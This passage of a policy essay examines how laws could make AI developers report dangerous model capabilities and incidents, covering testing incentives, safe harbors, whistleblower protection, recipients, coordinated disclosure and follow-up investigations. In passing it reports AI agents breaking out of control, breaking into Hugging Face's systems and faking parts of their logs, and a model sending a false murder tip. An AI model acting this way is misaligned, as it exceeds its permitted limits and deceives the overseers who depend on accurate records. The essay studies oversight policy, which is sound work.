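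The last part is important for AI because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. A researcher who tells only one company may leave several others exposed. Companies that build products on the model may also need to know.

The proposal concerns flaws in general and would not by itself inform a government about a rise in risk. But it would work well alongside a duty on developers to report. Once a researcher has sent a developer a dated report with steps to reproduce a flaw, the developer can't easily claim that it didn't know. If the flaw is serious enough, the researcher's report could start the developer's deadline for reporting to the government. The law would then need to oblige only the developer, which has lawyers to help it comply.

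## Does a duty to report discourage testing and candor?

A duty to report can discourage both testing and candor. A developer that has to report only what it finds can avoid reporting by testing less, or by recording its findings so vaguely that none clearly qualifies. In the opening example, the developer could have skipped the January test or cut it from two weeks to two days. Its staff could also have written "good progress on security tasks" instead of saying that the model can break into well-defended systems. The authority would then be no better informed than before the law, and the developer would know less about its own model.

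Arnold and Llerena raise the objection that if a risk assessment triggers the duty to report, and no law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, a company gains by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. The states' internal-use summaries come close to this design, because they cover "any" assessment a large developer happens to have made.

A duty to report is more likely to discourage testing for some dangers than for others. Customers pay for models that write and repair software well, and such a model will usually be good at hacking too, so its developer could hardly avoid noticing that ability. But nobody pays for a model that deceives its monitors or helps an amateur make a virus, so a developer loses few sales by not testing for those abilities.

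### When testing less pays

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose a new AI model has a 40% chance of being dangerous enough to require a report. A thorough test costs $3 million and always reveals the danger. A light test costs $1 million and reveals the danger only a quarter of the time. With the light test, there is a 10% chance that the developer finds the danger and has to report it, and a 30% chance that the model is dangerous but the test misses it.

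Each report costs the developer $50 million in delays, bad publicity and legal trouble. Each missed danger costs it $20 million on average, through later accidents and lawsuits. The fine for inadequate testing is $1 million, and the regulator has a 20% chance of catching a developer that deserves it. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

Thorough test: 3 + (0.4 × 50) = 23

Light test: 1 + (0.1 × 50) + (0.3 × 20) + (0.2 × 1) = 12.2

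The light test saves the developer almost $11 million. Without a duty to report, the thorough test would have been cheaper, so in this example the duty creates the financial incentive to test less carefully. Across 100 such models, the developer would discover 40 dangers without the duty and only 10 with it.

| Situation | Thorough test | Light test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $3 million | $7 million | Thorough |
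| Duty to report, as above | $23 million | $12.2 million | Light |
| Fine rises to $20 million | $23 million | $16 million | Light |
| Fine rises to $20 million and the chance of being caught to 80% | $23 million | $28 million | Thorough |
| Cost of a report falls to $10 million | $7 million | $8.2 million | Thorough |

More generally, if a report costs *R* million dollars, the fine is *F* million and the chance of being caught is *q*, testing less pays when:

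2 + 0.3 × (R − 20) > q × F

When a report costs $50 million, the expected fine has to exceed $11 million to make thorough testing worthwhile. A $1 million fine, the most that California can charge for a violation, would be too small even if the state caught every offender. With a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $55 million. The alternative is to lower the cost of a report. With the original fine, thorough testing becomes the cheaper choice once a report costs less than $14 million.

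Real developers don't choose their tests purely out of self-interest, and many of their researchers would want to know about a danger even if finding it hurt the company. The numbers also leave out the harm to everyone else, which the law is meant to prevent.

### Requiring developers to look

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum amount of testing. A developer that skipped a required test would break the law whether or not its AI model was dangerous, and a regulator can check whether a test took place much more easily than it can work out what a skipped test would have found. In the theoretical model, the requirement raises the chance that a developer who avoids testing is caught.

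The drawback is that someone has to write the requirements and keep rewriting them as models like Astra become too capable for the existing tests. A developer can also run a required test badly, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time, so the rules would have to cover how thoroughly developers test as well as what they test for.

A government could run the tests itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented in June on a proposed framework that would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release a model if CAISI hadn't finished evaluating it by a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

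Periodic reports also reduce the problem because they are due whatever the developer finds, so filing one is not an admission that something is wrong. Arnold and Llerena add that evaluation organizations like METR favor periodic reports partly because they remove an incentive to rush assessments before a release. Such a report should list the tests the developer didn't run as well as those it did, so that readers can at least see when a developer has tested less.

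But a periodic report with bad news is still unpleasant to send. Suppose $15 million of the $50 million cost of a report comes from the attention that any filing attracts. Routine filing would remove that $15 million, but the light test would still be $6.3 million cheaper. Companies also tend to repeat the same text in periodic reports.

Neither remedy does much to prevent vague records. GovAI's policy brief of September 18, by Zaheed Kara, recommends specifying what data frontier developers must preserve. A manager can summarize a test result vaguely, but logs of what the model did are harder to make vague, although keeping them securely costs money.

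### Evidence from data breaches

Laws on data breaches have the same weakness. A company that never notices a theft of its customers' data does not have to notify anyone. Every US state has had such a law since 2018, and the laws differ enough for researchers to compare them.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied reports of identity theft in a Federal Trade Commission database from 2000 to 2020. He compared each state that adopted a given provision with a weighted average of states without it. He chose the weights so that the average closely followed the adopting state's rate of identity-theft reports before the law. His estimate of the provision's effect is the difference between the two rates afterward.

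| Provision | Average change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | −5.6% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% |
| Company must also notify credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notification | −9.3% |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Encrypted data counts if the thief could decrypt it | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

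The largest fall came from closing a loophole. Most states exempt encrypted data, which a thief can't read without the key, but many laws didn't say whether the exemption still applied if the thief took the key too. The state AI laws exclude deception in tests designed to elicit it, and that exclusion could turn out to be a similar loophole.

The last row is surprising, because one would expect companies to abuse the right to decide that a breach is harmless. Kesari suggests this may be because states with this exemption usually make the company investigate first, and some require it to report the investigation to the attorney general even if consumers never hear about the breach. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity then has a reason to investigate carefully and keep its data secure. An AI law could copy this by excusing a developer from *public* disclosure if it had tested thoroughly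 and sent the authority its results.

This evidence deserves only moderate weight. Kesari measured reports of identity theft, so he can't show whether companies searched for breaches more or less. The effects also varied between states, and some saw increases. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found a similar fall of 5.7% from the basic laws. But Kesari cites one paper that found no effect on identity theft and another that found the opposite of his results on encryption, time limits and the low-risk exemption. The second paper also found that notifying regulators helps, so that finding is probably the most reliable.

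Data breaches also tend to come to light when criminals use the stolen data, which gives a company a reason to find the breach before someone else does. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model, however, may stay hidden for as long as the developer likes.

### Protecting those who report

The other group of remedies reduces the developer's legal risk from reporting. A safe harbor removes penalties, while a use limit leaves them in place but bars the authority from using the report to impose them.

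California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a developer might want either. The complaint relies partly on the company's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state may have good reasons to sue, but a cautious lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that not counting such incidents is safer.

Kolt and colleagues recommended a safe harbor in 2024, and GovAI's brief now proposes piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. A pilot is a sensible way to start, since nobody knows how much more developers would disclose under a safe harbor. The brief also proposes mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious incidents. Both would make reporting more burdensome, so developers may need some protection just to stay as candid as they are now.

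A broad enough safe harbor could let a developer report a dangerous model, release it anyway and owe nothing to the people it harmed. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other obligations. A narrower safe harbor could waive fines for a problem that the developer reported promptly and fixed, while still letting victims sue. Similarly, the Aviation Safety Reporting System doesn't protect pilots who break rules deliberately.

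Use limits can make later enforcement very difficult, because officials who have read a report may struggle to prove that they found their other evidence without its help. In 1990, a US appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because the trial judge had not made sure that witnesses were unaffected by what North had told Congress under a similar protection. The limits in Representative Moran's bill are less strict about evidence from other sources.

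Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for discovering a problem first. This could show which kinds of failure are common. It would be little help with the hacking model in the opening example, because officials can't ask about a model's safeguards without knowing whose model it is. There are also so few frontier developers that officials might guess which one a report came from.

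### Learning and punishment

These protections all weaken the authority's power to punish, and that is hard to avoid. An authority needs many reports to learn from failures, including guesses, embarrassing details and accounts of near misses, but people who expect punishment write short reports and have lawyers check them. The authority may also want to share reports widely without names. If it wants to punish a company, however, it must be able to prove who did what, and it has to publish at least the outcome for the punishment to deter others.

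Wei and Heim therefore suggest that pursuing both goals could require two systems, such as a voluntary one for learning, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's systems, and one through which citizens' reports could lead to audits. Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) similarly argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. The AI industry already distinguishes some of these functions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) discusses channels that could reinforce one another.

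In the opening example, the developer would have to tell the authority in January that its model could break into well-defended systems, and would face penalties if it didn't. Its researchers could separately report to another body, which would have no power to punish, and explain why three earlier tests had missed this ability. The first report would contain the facts needed to respond to the danger, and the second would help other developers improve their tests.

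Two systems cost more to run than one and are easier to misuse. A developer might submit an awkward fact to the protected system and then claim to have reported it, so the law would have to say that a voluntary report never satisfies the mandatory duty. The body that collects voluntary reports would also need permission to pass on reports of urgent danger, and each such exception gives people a reason to trust the body less.

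### The task force's call for flexibility

On November 12, the White House's Super Intelligence Force discussed how a different group of companies, critical infrastructure providers such as banks and energy firms, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) both describe the protection as one for infrastructure providers. According to Constantin, the task force also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

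The Force then urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity flaws and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarizes a think tank's newsletter, says the aim was to limit liability for companies *affected by* AI-driven attacks. The Force argued that existing security standards may be outdated, so a company could follow them and still be attacked successfully.

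In the July attack, this protection would have been meant for Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) instead interprets the recommendation as a call for regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out attacks, but the other accounts make that reading unlikely.

A presidential memo that followed in December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and ease companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). According to the Korean news site iNews24, the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies remain responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a repeat. A developer could perhaps use this protection if someone broke into its systems. But a test showing that its model has become better at hacking is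 neither a security flaw nor an incident, so the memo probably doesn't protect the kind of report that developers have most reason to avoid.

### Penalties for silence

Protection works better if silence is also penalized. In October, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, Stan reports, but they attached no penalty. Constantin writes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late this year, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Such discoveries by outsiders raise a silent company's chance of being caught, which in the model matters as much as the size of the fine.

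Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. The authority would already hold the money, so it would not have to win a lawsuit to collect it. But the deposit would need to be very large to matter to a company with billions in revenue, and someone would have to judge good faith.

Heavy penalties have two drawbacks. They encourage defensive filing, as they have among banks. They can also discourage a developer that has missed a deadline from reporting late. If it discovers in October that its test records from May contain a reportable incident, a fine for every day of delay gives it a strong reason to stay quiet. In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency offered lower fines to chemical companies that found and reported their own omissions. An AI law could make a similar offer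 permanently available to developers.

### Employees who speak up

A regulator can't easily tell whether a test that found nothing was careful or careless, but the employees who ran it can. They are therefore the main check on a developer that avoids looking for risks or writes vaguely about what it finds, provided they can speak up without losing their jobs.

California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, whether they go to the government or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The developer can't use a contract to stop them. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and normally inform the company's directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must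 prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Contracts can greatly affect how candid people are. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from exit agreements that had put their vested shares at risk if they criticized the company.

SB 53's special protections leave out many people who might know about a danger. An engineer who saw the January result while working on something else would not qualify, nor would a contractor or an outside evaluator. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous model may be legal. The danger also has to be catastrophic, so a risk of ten deaths is not enough. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist.

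EU law protects more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, covers contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it may cover some outside evaluators. They can report directly to an authority, and can go public if the authority doesn't act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported.

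The directive's main limit is that it protects only reports about breaches of EU law, including likely future ones, and a new danger isn't necessarily a breach. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risk. An employee could therefore often present an ignored danger as a breach, though someone without a lawyer may not want to risk their career on that argument.

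Even a small chance that each employee will speak up can change a developer's incentives. Suppose 12 people know that a test was deliberately weak, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

This raises the total chance of being caught from the regulator's own 20% to about 57%. With a $20 million fine, the light test in the earlier model would then cost about $23.4 million, slightly more than the thorough one. With a $1 million fine, the light test would still be far cheaper.

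Colleagues don't decide independently whether to complain, and a company that punished the first person to do so could silence the other eleven. Whistleblowers also need something to report. An employee can point to a violation if the developer skips a test the law requires, but if no law or company promise required the test, the employee knows only that nobody ran it.

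## Who should receive the reports, how fast, and what should follow?

Even a prompt and candid report does little good if it reaches people who can't understand it or act on it. AI companies' promises have often been vague about who would receive a report. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more protection than one of the company's safety standards provides.

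According to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed that the body receiving reports should coordinate urgent responses, investigate root causes and look for early signs of larger harms. Few existing bodies could do all three well.

### Five possible recipients

| Recipient | Expertise | Power to act | Independence | Ability to keep secrets |
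|---|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency office, such as California's | Disasters and cyberattacks, probably less in testing AI | Can alert others, but can't restrict a model | Answers to the governor | Good: public records law doesn't apply to the reports |
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Technical, but short of staff | Can demand data, order changes and fine companies | Part of the European Commission, which also promotes European AI | Good: bound by the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
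| Testing institute, such as the US center | High, but on a small budget | None over releases | Doubtful at present | Good: already handles companies' secrets |
| Intelligence-led body, such as the Super Intelligence Force | High on attackers, less on models | Mostly informal pressure | Low, because political appointees run it | Very good, perhaps too good |
| Industry forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Very high | None over its members | Low, because AI companies run it | Good among members |

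California's Office of Emergency Services works with police and hospitals, so it would be a sensible agency to receive a report of the July attack in the opening example. The January report would be a technical finding about a model that had harmed nobody, and the office would probably need outside help to interpret it.

A testing institute could check the January result itself. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, raises doubts about the center's independence. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The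 center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to its science and cybersecurity chiefs.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The AP did not describe a case of this happening, and some people think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. More money would help, because the center's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But the halt in publication is worrying whatever the reason, since outsiders can't check for political influence on findings they never see. If Congress made the center a recipient of the reports, it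 should also give the director a fixed term and require regular publication.

Intelligence agencies are good at keeping secrets and know a lot about possible attackers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like nuclear power and aviation, and calls for mandatory incident rules aimed at threats to national security. But an intelligence agency may have its own uses for a hacking ability. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years. It told Microsoft in early 2017, after someone stole its attack tool. That May, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals. An intelligence-led body that learned of the January result might also be slow to warn the people who could fix the flaws.

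A civilian regulator with powers like the AI Office's is the strongest candidate to receive reports, because its main weakness is a shortage of staff, which money can fix. It could ask a testing institute to check findings and intelligence agencies to assess threats, without letting either decide whether anyone acts on a report. The United States has no such regulator for AI. Representative Moran's bill would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees CAISSI but also sits in the president's cabinet and promotes American business.

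### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has a custom for handling dangerous knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and often waits 45 or 90 days before publishing, so that the maker can fix it first. O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this custom to AI abilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security, many of which could also help defenders. Their process works like this:

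1. A *finder*, such as a developer or an independent researcher, discovers the ability.
2. The finder reports it to a *coordinator*, a clearinghouse within the US government. The law would require some of these reports, and others would be voluntary.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to *defenders*, who are organized into working groups led by particular agencies.
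4. The defenders analyze the danger and prepare for it.
5. The public learns of the ability later, after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

The main difference from ordinary software is that the AI company often can't fix the problem alone. If a model can break into hospital computers, the hospitals and their software suppliers have to act too. O'Brien and colleagues give an example in which a developer finds a hacking ability in its model before release, and the government and AI companies use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. In the opening example, software makers could start using the model under supervision in January, to find and fix flaws before criminals got access to it in May.

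Their second example is an open-source biology tool that becomes meaningfully better at helping people design pathogens. Nobody can recall software that strangers have already copied, so the government has to track progress and develop countermeasures gradually. An early report still helps, but it provides much less protection than in the hacking case.

The process depends heavily on the coordinator being able to pick out the important reports. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could flood the coordinator with defensive reports, and cite trouble at the CyberTipline, the US hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. They suggest that companies and agencies agree on common terms for describing capabilities and ranking their urgency. They also found that no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as models that deceive people or act autonomously. The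 coordinator could therefore have nowhere to send even a good report about one of these dangers.

### What exists now

The best-developed channel connects companies with one another. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats of unauthorized access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum created legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which competitors can violate by exchanging secrets.

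In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how companies were implementing and using the agreement. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum said that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements, but it gave no examples. Members may use what they learn for nine purposes, which include improving safeguards, evaluations and incident plans but not warning a hospital or a maker of vulnerable software. The Forum is exploring how to share information with governments, but for now it can replace only a small part of what O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

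On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies, NIST (the standards agency that houses CAISSI), NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents, including notifying the government. The practices cover control incidents and near misses. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent seriously oversteps its operator's limits without being told to by the operator or an attacker. Unlike the definitions in most of the state laws, this one doesn't require an injury.

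It would still leave out the January test. The testers asked the model to break into well-defended systems, and it did, so the model took no uninstructed action and there was no near miss.

In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed an early warning system for much the same dangers.

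### A staged timetable

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline can produce unreliable reports if it assumes that the company has already found the root cause. This is a good reason to ask for very little at first, as the EU's incident rules do, but a poor reason to let the authority wait. One possible timetable has three stages:

| Stage | What the developer sends | Ongoing breach | New ability in a secured, unreleased model |
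|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | Which model, what happened or what the test showed, whether the danger is continuing, whom to call | Within 24 hours | Within 7 days |
| Fuller report | Evidence, state of the safeguards, who may be affected | Within 14 days | Within 30 days, and before internal use |
| Final account | Cause or full assessment, fixes and tests of those fixes | Within 60 days of the breach ending | Before release |

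An ongoing breach needs the shortest deadline because the damage can grow by the hour. Prompt notice lets victims disconnect computers, change passwords and save evidence that might otherwise disappear. A new ability in a well-guarded model can't hurt outsiders until the model escapes or someone releases, steals or misuses it. A few extra days let the developer repeat a surprising test and rule out a simple mistake.

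But giving the developer more time leaves defenders with less. Suppose software makers need 60 days to find and fix the flaws that the hacking model can exploit. The authority takes 14 days to assess a report and pass it on, and the release is on May 1. A first notice on January 17 gives the software makers 90 days. If the developer spends 60 days on a full analysis and reports on March 11, the software makers get only 37.

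The longer deadline should also end as soon as the reason for it no longer applies. If someone stole the model on January 12, or staff gave it unsupervised internet access, the developer should have to report within a day. The same deadline should apply to an ability discovered in a model that the public already uses.

These deadlines don't help if nobody looks at the evidence. Hoefer points out that Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September. A law could therefore set a separate deadline for reviewing the logs of tests in which agents might reach real systems.

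### What to keep secret

A useful report can do harm if the wrong people read it. It might contain the exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards, a list of unfixed software flaws, or details of how the company protects its weights. Competitors could learn how the developer trained the model. Even from a bare statement that the model can do something new, they would learn that it is possible. Hoefer adds that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

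Splitting each report in two would reduce these risks. A short summary could go to everyone who needs to prepare, and a technical annex with the working attack methods could be restricted to a few named officials. Those officials would need excellent security, since an archive of every developer's most dangerous findings would be an obvious target for spies.

When to tell the public depends on what people can do with the news. If an attack is under way and people can protect themselves by updating their software, they should be told immediately. If the only fix is still being written, early publicity mostly helps attackers. The Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic in October that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", as Curi and colleagues report. That expectation was reasonable for fake visa applications that had already stopped, but it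 would be reckless as a general rule for unpatched flaws.

Secrecy also needs an end date, because an embarrassed company or government can keep finding reasons to extend it. The rules could require the developer to publish a summary by the time it releases the model, or within 90 days if it plans no release. An authority that wanted to extend the secrecy would have to give its reasons to a court or a legislative committee.

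### Sharing across borders

A model trained in California could be used against a hospital in Germany, so warnings need to cross borders. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU, if they have an arrangement with those countries that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The exchange must also be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements.

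This permits sharing but doesn't require it, and the wording may exclude the most useful partners. Neither the UK's AI Security Institute nor CAISSI is a regulator in the ordinary sense. The AI Office might therefore be unable to show a detailed warning about a model to the foreign experts best able to check it, unless a government department with regulatory powers passed it on.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law doesn't mention foreign governments, so the office probably can't send a report directly to the British government or the EU. The federal government could pass one on but wouldn't have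 to. The January result isn't a critical safety incident, so there would be no incident report to send.

Developers can warn other governments themselves, but OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the breach of the country's Medicare portal, which shows the weakness of relying on developers to do so. A better law would let the authority share urgent warnings with any foreign body that had signed a confidentiality agreement, even if that body wasn't a regulator. A common report form would also help, because a developer shouldn't have to write several versions of the same notice during an emergency.

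### After the report arrives

An authority's first power should be to demand more data. That power is useless if the developer has deleted the data, so GovAI's September brief recommends that the law specify what developers must preserve. For a dangerous test result, this should include the prompts, the tools the model had and a record of its actions, as well as the score. The federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, which is sensible given that the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their logs.

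GovAI also recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. An authority can't demand records until it knows which company has them. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, it took another five days for OpenAI to announce that the agents were its own.

GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's consent and left important questions unanswered. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a good precedent. It investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticize the regulator as freely as the company. Congress made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s for much the same reason.

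For a new ability, the equivalent of a crash investigation is for government testers to repeat the developer's test and try variations, such as giving the model better tools or more time. They might find that the result was a fluke, or that the developer had underestimated the ability.

If the danger is real, the authority needs to make sure the developer reduces it. GovAI proposes that developers write plans to fix failures, that someone check whether they carried out the plans, and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. A patch may stop one version of an attack but not the next, so testers should attack the repaired safeguard again before the developer relies on it. The Transportation Department has to answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days, and an AI developer could have a similar duty to answer its investigators.

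Restricting a model is the most drastic step. Short of a ban, the authority could order better protection of the weights, limit access to vetted users or delay a release until software makers had fixed the worst flaws in their products. It should have to state its evidence and allow a quick appeal, especially since political appointees might otherwise use the power to punish a company they disliked. In an emergency, the order could take effect while the appeal was pending.

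The authority may also do nothing. The Frontier Model Forum rightly warns that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after it knew of the danger. A law could give officials 30 days to decide whether to act on a serious report and require them to record their reasons. If they ignored a warning and a disaster followed, an inquiry could find out who read it and why they thought it was safe to wait.
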